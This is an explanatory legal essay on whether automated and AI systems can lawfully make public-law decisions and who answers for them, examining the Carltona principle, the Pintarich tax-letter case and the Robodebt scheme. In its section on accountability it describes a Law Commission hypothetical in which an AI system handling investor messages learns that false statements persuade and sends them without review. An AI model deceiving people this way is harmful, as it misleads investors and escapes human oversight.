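# Can an AI system make a legal decision, and who is accountable for it?

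## What counts as a legal decision, and why courts ask about a mind

Automated decision-making is the use of software to produce all or part of an outcome that affects a person's legal position, such as a tax bill, a visa or a welfare payment. In *iDecide* (2019), Melissa Perry, a judge of Australia's Federal Court, traced the first Australian government system to 1994. But public law, which controls how officials use their powers, developed around human officials. The Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, plans a project on the subject. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) lists as unanswered the basic question of whether a public body may lawfully use such a system to carry out a function that a statute gives it.

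Suppose a woman claims help with her rent under a statute under which an officer "may" pay her if the officer "is satisfied" that she is in hardship. The agency could handle her claim in several ways.

It could use a program that subtracts her rent from her income and pays her if the remainder is below a set figure. A programmer wrote every step, and anyone with the code could redo the calculation by hand. This kind of rule-based software follows what Huggins calls an "if this then that" logic in *Addressing Disconnection*, a study of Australian administrative law.

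Or the agency could give the officer a model that scores new claims for risk. The model derived its scoring rule from patterns in past claims; nobody wrote it. Such rules can be very hard to trace. Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, cites a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending, which contained 4.2 million interdependent decision points.

The agency could also use an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction. The agent opens the file, compares the bank statements with the tenancy agreement, and requests a missing page from the landlord. It then finds no hardship and writes and sends the refusal, without any officer seeing the claim.

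How the software works does not determine how much a human does, because a formula can run unattended and an agent can be limited to preparing a draft. *The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) distinguishes six roles for software, ranging from setting out options for an official to doing everything alone. In one of the roles in between, the software carries out an outcome unless a human overrides it.

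If the woman wants to contest a refusal, she faces three questions. The first is whether there was a decision, meaning an act by which someone holding a legal power settled her claim with legal effect. The second is whether that decision was the officer's, the minister's or the agency's. The third is who is accountable for it, and how. Answering one question may not answer the others, since a refusal may be legally valid and belong to the minister even though nobody in the department can explain it.

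### Satisfied, and by what

Under the statute in the example, payment depends on whether an officer is satisfied that the woman is in hardship, not simply on whether she is. Drafters choose such wording to leave the judgement of the facts to the officer. On judicial review, a court's check on whether a public decision was lawful, the judge asks whether the officer reached the conclusion lawfully, not whether the judge would have reached the same one. The wording also requires somebody to hold that conclusion. If no officer has formed a view, a condition of the power is not met, even if the figure on the letter is accurate.

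Other legal rules rest on the same assumption. Huggins notes that Australian courts have looked for an "active intellectual process" where a statute requires an official to consider something. In *Doody*, a case about prison terms, the House of Lords required the British Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working".

The majority of an Australian appeal court went further in 2018, in *Pintarich*, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act. Casale found no such requirement in UK law, where courts usually review the final outcome without asking what a decision is. That may change. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, told government lawyers in a November lecture, *AI and Public Law*, that courts will have to grapple with whether an automated system's output is a "decision" within the meaning of the relevant statute.

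A person's legal rights often depend on whether a government action counts as a decision. Under Australia's main judicial review statute, passed in 1977, a person can challenge a decision only if it is "final or operative and determinative", a test that a risk score may well fail if the officer remains free to ignore it. The same statute lets people demand reasons for decisions. Decisions also commonly carry a right to merits review, in which another body considers the matter afresh and can substitute a better outcome. Whether something is a decision also determines when an agency has finished, so a claimant may want a favourable letter, as well as a refusal, to count as one, because the agency then cannot go back on it. Huggins infers that if review requires human input, each step of automation puts more government action beyond the courts' reach.

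### Officials who act as the minister

Whose decision it is depends first on the rule against delegation. When a statute names the holder of a power, that person must exercise it personally unless the statute allows them to delegate it. Parliament chose the holder, and Sales points out that improper delegation lets the holder avoid a responsibility that is theirs.

If the rule applied literally to ministers, government could not function. The English Court of Appeal addressed this problem in 1943 in *Carltona*, a challenge to a wartime order requisitioning a factory. The court said that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no Minister could ever personally attend to them", and that responsible officials normally carried them out under the minister's authority. Under what is now called the Carltona principle, the official acts as the minister's alter ego, not as a delegate with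 a power of his own. The decision is legally the minister's, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. According to Daly's *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*, Australia and Canada also follow the principle, although a statute can displace it by requiring the minister to exercise a power personally.

Courts have limited when others may exercise a minister's powers. In *Oladehinde* (1991) Lord Griffiths accepted that immigration inspectors could act for the Home Secretary on deportation, but only because they had "suitable seniority"; the two inspectors had 22 and 24 years' service. In *Bourgass* (2015) the UK Supreme Court refused to treat prison managers as the minister's alter ego when they kept inmates in solitary confinement beyond 72 hours, because the 72-hour rule existed so that someone outside the prison would check the decision. In *Adams* (2020) the same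 court held a detention unlawful because the Secretary of State had not authorised it personally. Lord Kerr suggested that the more serious the consequences of a power, the less readily a court should assume that others may use it.

Casale argues that courts should restrain learned systems by applying Carltona, the principle that officials may exercise a minister's powers on the minister's behalf. A judge who cannot trace how a model reached its output cannot tell whether it relied on something irrelevant, but can still ask whether the minister was entitled to give this power to this system. Carltona's limits would then apply to software. A system might be allowed to sort routine claims but not to predict who will reoffend, and courts would consider its technical record in place of an official's seniority. The line of responsibility to the minister would also have to remain unbroken, which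 is harder when a private vendor built the model.

Two American scholars, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, doubt that courts would treat the use of an algorithm as delegation. They argue that machines have no interests, that officials keep control of what the algorithm is for, and that an algorithm is typically a measuring tool, which officials have always been free to use. Casale replies that a learned system finds its own correlations, can bring back an excluded factor through a proxy, and keeps changing after deployment. The point about proxies is sound, but the point about change holds only for systems that keep learning in use, and many agencies will run a model whose parameters stay fixed until someone retrains it. The reply is also in tension with the idea that the system is the minister's alter ego, because a system looks more like a separate decision-maker as officials lose control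 of it.

David Illingworth takes the opposite view in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, a 2020 essay for the English Bar Council. Illingworth reads *Oladehinde* as requiring a minister to hand over authority consciously and to be able, rationally, to accept responsibility for the output. It is doubtful that a minister can do so when nobody can state a rational basis for that output, and Illingworth cites a judge's earlier comparison of arbitrary decisions to "spinning a coin or consulting an astrologer". Illingworth allows that a minister may be able to delegate to a system they have found explicable, fair and unbiased, but proposes legislation to resolve the uncertainty.

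Perry would likewise require express authority. In Perry's view, a power to act through human officers, or to delegate to them, cannot be assumed to cover a machine, and it is unclear whether the delegate would be the programmer, the policy-maker or the computer. Six years later Sales said in almost the same words that such a power cannot be assumed, though this is a caution, not a ruling. Sales added that where an official actively decides with software as an aid, the agency's power to work that way may not be a significant issue. Where no human takes part in the individual case, the agency must first ask whether it has the power to decide like this at all. Delegation is therefore unlikely to be a problem for the officer with the risk score, but it could be one for the agent that sends its own letters, and for the formula if it runs unattended. Some legislatures have responded with computer-decision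 provisions, which treat a program's output as an official's decision. Perry calls these provisions "highly artificial constructs".

### Keeping an open mind

The word "may" in the rent statute gives the officer discretion, a power to choose between outcomes after weighing the particular case. The officer can follow a policy but must stay willing to hear why a case falls outside it. An official who refuses to listen has, in legal terms, fettered their discretion, and a court can set the result aside. In *Lavender*, an English case of 1970, the housing minister had a policy of refusing planning permission whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge held that the housing minister had not really made the decision Parliament had made him responsible for.

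The rule assumes that whoever holds a discretion can be persuaded by argument. A fixed formula therefore breaks the rule whenever the statute leaves a choice, but not where the statute itself dictates the sum. With a risk score, the danger is that the officer may stop examining the case. Casale cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who relied on a faulty automated aid were right 59% of the time, against 97% for people without one. An official's signature at the end of the process therefore proves little about whether the official considered the case. Sales would look for an official who exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the outcome, and considered all the relevant data. On that approach, the law may limit AI to supporting work, such as flagging files for closer attention, when a decision involves discretion. As a counterargument,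 Sales noted that British courts give growing weight to the consistent application of published policy, which software does well.

Sales also described automated systems as applying rigid criteria, or one statistical model, to every case. He thought AI ill-suited, "certainly at the moment", to judgements such as whether a person is of good character. This objection applies more to the formula and the score than to an agent that reads the whole file, including a letter about circumstances nobody foresaw. The stronger objection to the agent is that the officer Parliament chose to hold the power has weighed nothing, even if the agent took everything into account.

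### What it means to answer for an outcome

A person or body accountable for an outcome may have to explain it, correct it, pay compensation, or face a personal sanction such as a fine or dismissal. A legal system can impose one of these without the others.

Explanation is the form that opaque software threatens most directly. British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts add it where fairness requires. Courts also distrust reasons that an official writes after a challenge has begun. In an earlier paper, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) suggested that where an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and order a human to take it again. The 2025 lecture makes a weaker proposal, that the authority should bear the burden of explaining its system where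 there are signs of a systemic fault.

To correct a decision, a court usually sets it aside and the agency decides again. When software is involved, a fault that one claimant proves may have affected thousands who never sued. Sales expected courts to look for orders that do justice to the claimant and give the authority time to repair the software, without forcing it to scrap a system that generally works.

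The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) starts from the fact that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. An injured person who wants compensation must find a human or an organisation to claim against, and there may be many: the developer of the model, the firm that prepared the data, the company that packaged the product, and the deployer that put it to use. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system very likely owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have acted reasonably. The data firm may have contributed to the error but owe the patient no such duty. The possible result is that nobody is liable, which the Commission calls a "liability gap". It adds that the law already leaves some harms uncompensated.

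Personal sanctions often require proof of a state of mind. The Commission gives an example similar to the agent with the rent claim. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements persuade investors, and sends them without any employee reading them. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know of any particular false statement, and if testing had made the risk look remote, a prosecutor might be unable to prove recklessness either.

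Courts convict companies of offences that require knowledge, even though companies have no minds. They do so by attribution, a legal rule that treats an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or body. The law can therefore hold an entity responsible without finding the required state of mind in the entity itself. But courts generally attribute to a company the knowledge of a human, such as a director, and in the investor example there is no human whose knowledge the court could attribute. Parliament could write a different rule, or go further and make some AI systems legal persons, with their own rights and duties, as companies are. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports the Commission's view that it was not yet clear that any system was advanced enough to warrant this.

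## A tax office letter held not to be a decision: Pintarich

The leading Australian case on whether a decision needs a human mind began as a dispute about interest on unpaid tax. Joseph Pintarich did not file his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 on time. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him an account for A$1,156,787.72. About A$821,000 of this was tax and about A$335,000 was the general interest charge, which the Tax Ombudsman's *In the interest of fairness* (2026) describes as, in effect, a charge for borrowing the unpaid money.

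Pintarich's accountant, Drew Smith, asked the office to remit (waive) all the interest. Under the statute, the Commissioner of Taxation "may" remit interest on a late payment if "satisfied" that one of several grounds exists. One ground is that the taxpayer did not cause the circumstances behind the delay and took reasonable steps to mitigate them. The widest ground is that remission is "otherwise appropriate". The Commissioner had delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and certain officers had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The office gave the request to one of these officers, Ian Celantano in Hobart. If Celantano granted it, the decision would legally be the Deputy Commissioner's.

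### A letter that its sender had not read

In early December Celantano and Pintarich spoke by phone, but they understood what they had agreed differently. According to Celantano's note of the call, the office wanted the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

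Celantano recorded a lump sum of A$821,762.75, which covered only the tax, in the office's computer system. He then keyed some details into a letter template. The system generated a letter dated 8 December and sent it from another location. Celantano did not read the letter before it was sent, and the tax office later explained that he could not have viewed or altered it, as the journalist Jotham Lian reported in *‘Fulsome survey of facts and evidence’ required*.

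In the letter, which carried the Deputy Commissioner's name, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The next sentence called this sum a "payout figure" that was "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Celantano had not expected that sentence and could not explain how it got there.

The software had probably added projected interest up to the payment date to the sum Celantano had recorded, and the template then described the total in words that suited a final settlement. The letter's total is A$17,352.68 more than Celantano's sum, or about A$327 for each of the 53 days until payment fell due. That is close to the A$314 or so a day that the office charged Pintarich in early January.

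The ANZ Bank lent Pintarich money in reliance on the letter, and he paid the A$839,115.43 on the due date. When Smith wrote in February to ask for an update, Celantano replied that the office was still reviewing the request to waive the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to waive it in full and demanded A$344,604.90 within 14 days. Smith asked it to reconsider. In August it refused again and told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error. By then the bill was A$361,222.47. After another request, the office waived a small part of the interest in May 2016, partly because its own letter had led him to borrow.

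Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set aside the 2016 decision. He argued that the Deputy Commissioner had already waived the interest in December 2014, so there was nothing left to decide and no power to reverse the waiver. Both sides argued the case on the basis that he would win if somebody had decided to waive the interest in December 2014, but the tax office said nobody had.

### A conclusion and its expression

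In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), Justice Tracey agreed with the tax office. Tracey treated the letter as possible evidence of a decision, not as the decision itself. He thought it "strained" to read the letter as a settlement of the whole debt, and more natural to read it as a request for the tax plus the interest that would accrue before payment. He also relied on *Guss*, a 2006 tax case in which a judge had said that a decision must result from some "deliberation, assessment or analysis". To waive the interest, an officer would have had to consider Pintarich's application, work out whether a statutory ground applied, and be satisfied that they had the authority to act.

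Celantano had done none of this. He believed he could waive no more than A$75,000, the limit an internal policy set for officers of his rank. His legal authority had no monetary limit. But his mistaken belief helped the tax office's case, because it was good evidence that he had not decided to waive more than four times that amount.

Pintarich appealed, and the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him two to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, first disagreed with Tracey about the letter. Its heading referred to Pintarich's "Income Tax Account", as did that of the November statement, which covered both tax and interest. The office had thanked him for promising to pay his "outstanding account", and paying a "payout figure" ordinarily ends a debt. The sum also expressly included interest up to the payment date. On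 the natural reading, therefore, the office had agreed that payment on time would discharge everything in the November account, and the letter communicated a decision to waive nearly all the interest.

Pintarich lost because the majority held that communicating a decision is not enough to make one. They held that a decision to remit interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an objective manifestation of that conclusion, such as a letter. Pintarich had the letter, but his lawyers had accepted all of Tracey's findings of fact, including that Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. Nobody suggested that another official had considered it.

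Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay, but the majority treated this as separate from any decision about the interest. They also distinguished *Goodin*, an earlier case in which a judge had tested a tax notice by its form and content rather than by what individuals privately understood. They said that case was about whether a notice was valid, not whether anyone had exercised a power.

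The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might leave taxpayers unsure whether they could rely on official letters. They answered that the facts were "quite unusual" and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

### Where the test came from

The majority took their test from *Semunigus*, a refugee case. On 12 June 1998 a member of Australia's Refugee Review Tribunal signed a ruling and handed it to the registry staff. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. The staff sealed copies of the ruling on 16 June, and a registrar wrote to the applicant two days later. If the member had already made the decision on 12 June, the tribunal no longer had power to consider the new arguments.

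Justice Finn held that the member had made a decision. He said a decision involves "reaching a conclusion on a matter as a result of a mental process" and then an overt act that makes the conclusion final, so that the decision-maker can no longer revisit it at will. The member met the second requirement by signing the ruling and handing it over.

Nobody in *Semunigus* doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the case; the dispute was only about which overt act had made the conclusion final. Finn therefore had no reason to consider what happens when an official sends out something that looks final without having reached a conclusion, and he introduced his description with the words "For present purposes". The appeal judges accepted the description in 2000, although they differed about how it applied, and later courts repeated it. *SZQOY* (2012), one of those later cases, was again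 about the overt act. In *He* (2017), the judges who approved Finn's words included Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich* a year later.

The majority of the Federal Court of Australia acknowledged that *Semunigus* was about a different issue. They thought Finn had accurately described what decisions generally involve, and saw no reason why this should not apply to waiving interest. That is weak support for a strict requirement, because describing what decisions generally involve does not show that every decision must involve it.

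The wording of the tax statute would have given the majority a firmer basis for its ruling. The Commissioner may waive interest on a late payment only if "satisfied" of one of the grounds, and Celantano had not been satisfied of any. The majority noted this as a possible further reason but did not rely on it. Relying on it would have limited the ruling to powers that depend on an official's state of mind. As it stands, the test can also apply to powers whose wording does not mention a state of mind.

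Pintarich also relied on *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome* (2015), a case from Western Australia. Two organisations had applied to a local council to hold a polo tournament on Cable Beach at the same time. The council granted one application, and the other organisation wanted its refusal reviewed. The court held that in granting the first application the council had also decided to refuse the second, whether or not anyone had considered refusing it. Chief Justice Martin added that Finn's description did not mean that every decision requires mental engagement.

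The *Pintarich* majority answered that *Polo* depended on unusual facts, because the beach could hold only one tournament, and on the meaning of "decision" in a statute about review. The factual distinction is sound, because giving Pintarich time to pay his tax did not logically require the office to waive his interest. But the majority also conceded that Finn's statement "may not be applicable in relation to all issues", so they did not claim to have defined a decision for every legal purpose.

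### Kerr's dissent

Kerr agreed with the majority about what the letter meant but disagreed about whether an official could later disown it. He began with purported decisions, which look like decisions but have a legal defect that allows a court to set them aside. In most judicial review cases, judges ask what separates a valid decision from a purported one, so their statements about decisions tend to describe valid ones. The issue in Pintarich's case was instead the minimum an official act must have to be either kind of decision.

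For Kerr, whether an official had made a decision depended on the facts and context, viewed from outside. A court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano easily met this test, because he was doing the job the office paid him to do, had authority to waive the interest, had discussed the request with Pintarich and his accountant, and meant to send a letter. Kerr contrasted this with a dog catcher issuing a tax demand, which anyone may safely ignore.

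Kerr then imagined that Celantano had dictated a letter setting out his real conclusions, that the typist had returned it with the wording of the 8 December letter, and that Celantano had signed it without checking. Kerr thought it obvious that the office would have to treat that letter as a decision, and he saw no difference when the mistake came from a template. Similarly, a court order that fails to express what the judge intended is still an order, which is why courts have a "slip rule" for correcting such mistakes.

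The majority's reasoning suggests the reply that the man in the example had reached a conclusion and expressed it badly, whereas Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. Kerr disagreed with that description of the facts. He thought Celantano had concluded that he should put off the interest request and meanwhile give Pintarich time to pay the tax, and that the template garbled this. Both descriptions fit the evidence. It is hard to see why so much should depend on which is correct, since Pintarich received the same letter either way and could not have known what had happened.

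Under the ruling, a decision exists only if an official has reached a conclusion. Kerr was most concerned that an agency could then avoid being bound by a letter through its own officer's evidence about what the officer was thinking, which the recipient could do little to contradict. He wrote that this would "turn on its head" basic administrative law. He also thought it artificial for the office to stand by the part of the letter that gave Pintarich time to pay while disowning the part about interest. The bank, which was not a party to the case, had also relied on the letter.

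His approach protects only people who had no reason to suspect a mistake. The tax office had told Pintarich that he did have a reason, because it kept sending him statements that showed the interest. But three of the four statements came before he paid. The letter made the settlement conditional on payment by 30 January, so the interest would have stayed on his account until he paid, even if the office had agreed to waive it. Only the statement of 5 February was inconsistent with his reading of the letter, and by then he had borrowed the money and paid it.

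Kerr also connected the case to automation. He wrote that the expectation that a human mental process precedes each decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". Departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk, and people became involved only when somebody asked for a review, so he doubted the majority's forecast that cases like this one would be rare.

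### Arguments the court did not rule on

The tax office had another way to correct its mistake. In *Bhardwaj* (2002) the High Court, Australia's highest court, accepted that an official body may sometimes treat its own seriously defective decision as no decision in law and decide again. The Deputy Commissioner could have argued that Celantano made a decision in December 2014, but that it was defective because he had not considered any of the statutory grounds. The office chose not to argue this. Kerr declined to guess why, and refused to decide the case in its favour on a point it had disclaimed.

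Pintarich might have received the same bill on that argument. But the office would have had to identify an error serious enough to justify reversing what it had told him, and the court would have examined how the office used its power. The office avoided both by arguing that it had made no decision, which left no use of power for the court to examine.

At the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wished to argue contract or estoppel. Under contract law, the letter would be an offer and his payment the acceptance. Estoppel can prevent someone from going back on a statement when another person has relied on it to their detriment. Both arguments depend mainly on what the office communicated and what Pintarich did in response, so they suited his situation better than an inquiry into Celantano's thinking.

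A week after the hearing, Pintarich applied to add the new arguments, and all three judges refused. An appeal court will not hear a new point if the other side could have answered it with evidence at the trial. The office said that it would have run its case very differently and brought more evidence, and the majority accepted this. They added that the office might also have cross-examined Pintarich's witnesses differently, for instance on whether relying on the letter had caused him any loss. Kerr thought the new arguments "not without potential merit" but agreed that they came too late. The case therefore establishes only that Pintarich had no remedy by judicial review, the route he had chosen at the start. It leaves open whether a person who relies on an automated letter could have a remedy by another route.

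### What the tax office did afterwards

The court ordered Pintarich to pay the tax office's costs of the appeal. Huggins (2018) reports in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had insufficient prospects of success. Huggins called the refusal a missed opportunity. It left the majority's test in place, but the High Court did not itself rule on what a decision is.

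Lian's *‘A bad look’* reports that at a parliamentary committee hearing soon afterwards, Senator Eric Abetz told tax officials that people should be able to rely on letters from government, and not learn later that a computer-generated letter did not count. "It is a bad look," Deputy Commissioner Robert Ravanello replied, adding that the office had tried to settle the case and was changing the letter.

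In 2019 the office published a statement on the ruling, which the law firm Sladen Legal quotes at length in *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. The office accepted that taxpayers should be able to rely on what it tells them and reported that it had replaced the unclear wording. It disclosed that its staff had used this template 82,217 times in the 12 months to October 2018, and Celantano gave evidence that there were "hundreds" of templates. The Tax Ombudsman's *Letters from the ATO* (2025) reports that the office sends more than 144 million letters and messages a year and finds their quality inconsistent. The majority did not have these figures when they predicted that the situation would seldom recur. Most of these letters will be accurate, but even a very low error rate would produce many like Pintarich's.

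Along with the apology, the office warned that taxpayers should look at all the surrounding facts, not just a document's wording, to work out whether it shows that somebody made a decision. Sladen Legal objected that this leaves taxpayers to discover what the office has decided, when the office ought to tell them. The firm also saw a risk for the office, since a taxpayer who receives a clear but unwelcome decision could use the same reasoning to argue that it was not a decision.

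A dissatisfied taxpayer also has few other options. The Tax Institute complained in its *Tax Ombudsman's review of the ATO's management of remission of interest charges* (2025) that taxpayers have no right to an internal review when the office refuses to waive interest. The office did reconsider Pintarich's request more than once, but by choice. It answered for the letter by rewriting the template, explaining itself to senators and waiving a little of the interest, while Pintarich bore the rest of the interest and the legal costs.

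### How far the ruling reaches

*Pintarich* involved little automation, although it is often cited as a case about automated decisions. A human officer handled the file, interviewed the taxpayer, formed a view about payment and started the process that sent the letter. The software supplied standard wording and an interest calculation. It did not assess whether Pintarich deserved relief and was not designed to. The tax office said in its 2019 statement that the case had not involved "intelligent" systems and established no wider principle about them.

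The Federal Court of Australia also did not have to decide whether the power to waive interest can be exercised without a decision. Both sides assumed that it cannot. A future litigant could challenge that assumption or argue that, under a particular statute, the output of an approved system is itself the exercise of the power.

Even so, the majority's reasoning applies more easily to full automation than to the facts of Pintarich, where Celantano at least had the request in front of him. When the AI agent refuses a rent claim before any officer has opened the file, the refusal letter is an overt act, but no official has reached a conclusion. The refusal therefore fails the majority's test unless the court accepts some substitute for the official's conclusion. A court in Rome reasoned similarly about software that assigned teachers to posts.

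An agency could argue that the thinking of the people who set up the system is enough, because its senior officials reached a conclusion in advance about every case with certain features and the program merely applies it. This is plausible for a simple formula under a statute that leaves no choice. It is much weaker where an officer must be satisfied about an individual's circumstances, and weaker still for a learned model, because its designers may not know how it will treat a given case. The majority did not need to consider this argument.

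The majority also did not say how much thinking is enough. Tracey had asked for deliberation, assessment or analysis, while the majority asked for a mental process of reaching a conclusion, which may be less demanding. An officer who approves 200 recommendations from a program in an hour has arguably reached 200 conclusions, but has hardly deliberated about any of them. If the majority's test is less demanding, an agency could satisfy it by having someone click "approve", which would do very little for the person affected. Commentators sometimes confuse the two tests. *The adequacy of judicial review*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, attributes Tracey's wording to the majority.

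Parliament can avoid these difficulties with a computer-decision provision. Huggins cites a journalist's July 2017 count of 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies. Nobody relied on one in *Pintarich*. Most of these provisions deal with who made the decision, but a 2026 Australian disability insurance law also provides for the required state of mind.

### Welcome letters and unwelcome ones

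Pintarich wanted the letter to be a decision because it favoured him. The test works badly for people in his position, and worse as automation increases. The majority said that an agency would usually need evidence that its letter was not based on a conclusion. If an officer dealt with the file, that evidence will be the officer's testimony, which a court may disbelieve. But an agency whose program did everything need only produce system records showing that no human looked at the case. An agency that automates completely could therefore hold citizens to the program's refusals in practice, since few people sue, and still withdraw any approval it regrets.

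The same reasoning can help someone who receives an unwelcome notice. If a statute lets an official impose a liability once satisfied of certain facts, and a program sends the demand without any official being satisfied, then nobody has exercised the power and the demand may have no legal basis. The New South Wales Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the state's government, has made a case study of a broadly similar system, the state revenue agency's automated process for recovering debts by taking money from people's bank accounts under garnishee orders. An agency that has defended itself by showing that no human thought about a letter will find it awkward to defend a garnishee order issued the same way.

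The benefit to the affected person depends on the type of notice. If an automated demand for money is void, the person owes nothing under it, but if an automated refusal is void, the woman with the rent claim still has no rent money. The agency has yet to decide her claim, and she can ask a court to order it to do so.

She may first have to persuade the court to hear her case. Hall & Wilcox warn that *Pintarich* may keep automated outputs outside Australia's main judicial review statute, which covers only "decisions". An agency could then prevent a court from reviewing an output by arguing that no human had thought about it, even when that is her complaint. She would also lose the right to demand reasons under the statute.

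The danger is real but narrower than Hall & Wilcox's account suggests. They present the ruling as an interpretation of the review statute, but the majority said that cases on what is reviewable under that statute gave them little or no help. The majority were asking whether someone had used the power to waive interest, and they distinguished *Polo* because it was about access to review. On that reasoning, a court could hold that an automated notice is a "decision" that someone can challenge, and then hold that it is invalid because no official reached the conclusion required by the statute granting the power. People can also reach the Federal Court by routes that do not depend on the word "decision", such as a claim for an injunction against a federal officer.

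*Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision" in the review statute. Huggins wants legal ideas of a decision to evolve more generally, as Kerr did, and warns that people harmed by errors in automated processes may otherwise have little redress. The article's proposal is easier to accept because it would let people bring a case to court without determining who wins. Kerr's approach would also bind the agency to what it sent, which can create other problems.

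In *Baumgarten*, a later Australian case, staff of the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, had sent a social media company a "complaint alert" about a post. The Commissioner had not intended the alert as a removal notice, which is a formal order under the online safety statute. It was still held to be a removal notice, so the regulator's actions counted for more than its intention. This reasoning is close in spirit to Kerr's dissent. It favoured review, because a regulator could otherwise get posts removed through informal messages that nobody could challenge.

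But a company that disobeys a removal notice faces a civil penalty. In *Actions speak louder than intent*, the law firm Moray & Agnew asks whether X broke the law by putting the post back up, and whether Instagram did by never taking it down, even though the Commissioner had not meant to order anything. If only outward appearance counted, a badly worded template could impose duties on people as easily as it could waive their debts. Kerr's test offers some protection because it depends on what the world at large would understand, and a reader may reasonably not take a message headed "alert" as an order. The majority's test treats the regulator's intention as decisive, so it would protect the companies completely but leave the person whose post disappeared with nothing to challenge.

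## Welfare debts and cancellations made by computer: Robodebt and the Targeted Compliance Framework

Pintarich's dispute began with one badly worded letter. In the same years, another part of the Australian government used software with a faulty calculation to demand money from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients. This became known as Robodebt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court ruling that approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026) called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

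### How averaging invented income

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings each fortnight, and the more they earn, the less benefit they receive. The tax office holds each person's total earnings for a longer period, such as a year. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

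Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
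| Apparent undeclared income per fortnight | None, as she made no claim | A$1,000 |

She now seems to have failed to report A$13,000 in earnings. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified rate), she would seem to owe A$6,500. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but this does not help her because she claimed no benefit in those fortnights.

The method gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. According to the ANU Reporter, when Whiteford noticed the problem in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

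When the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain. If they did not provide enough information, the department decided that they owed a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the scheme looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people would have needed payslips at least five years old. The department collected the money by reducing later benefits and taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts.

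### Nothing that could satisfy an official

A person's benefit for each fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight. Neither an annual total nor a failure to answer a letter shows how much a person earned in a particular fortnight. If the department had only averaged income to rely on, an official had no evidence on which to be lawfully satisfied that a debt existed.

This fault differs from the one in *Pintarich*, where no official had reached a conclusion. Even if a Robodebt official had carefully studied the averaged figure and sincerely concluded that the woman owed A$6,500, the debt would still have been invalid. The woman could have shown the fault from the calculation alone, without finding out what anyone at the department was thinking.

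The department had many warnings. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which carried out merits review of welfare decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. But each ruling corrected only the debt under review, and the department kept using the method for everyone else.

Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the Commonwealth (Australia's national government) agreed to orders declaring its demand invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the debt. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the court as having found the scheme unlawful. The orders concerned only Amato's debt and were made with the Commonwealth's consent, but the reasoning applied to every debt based on income averaging alone.

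The Amato orders treat the demand as a purported decision. A later settlement did the same. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the Commonwealth agreed to declarations that some decisions were "not validly made". Nobody had to show in either case that an automated demand was not a decision.

### What the Commonwealth paid

By then the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million of it from some 381,000 people. Katherine Prygodicz and other recipients had begun a class action on 19 November 2019, seeking damages for negligence and the return of money that the Commonwealth had no right to keep. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million, separate from the return of the money itself. The Human Rights Law Centre describes the settlement as interest for certain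 group members.

The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. The Commission's report, published on 7 July 2023, contained 57 recommendations, including one for a general legal framework for automation (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). The report also led to a second round of compensation. Thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021 became public, and some suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In September 2024 two group members asked for permission to appeal against the first settlement, and a year later the Commonwealth agreed to a new one.

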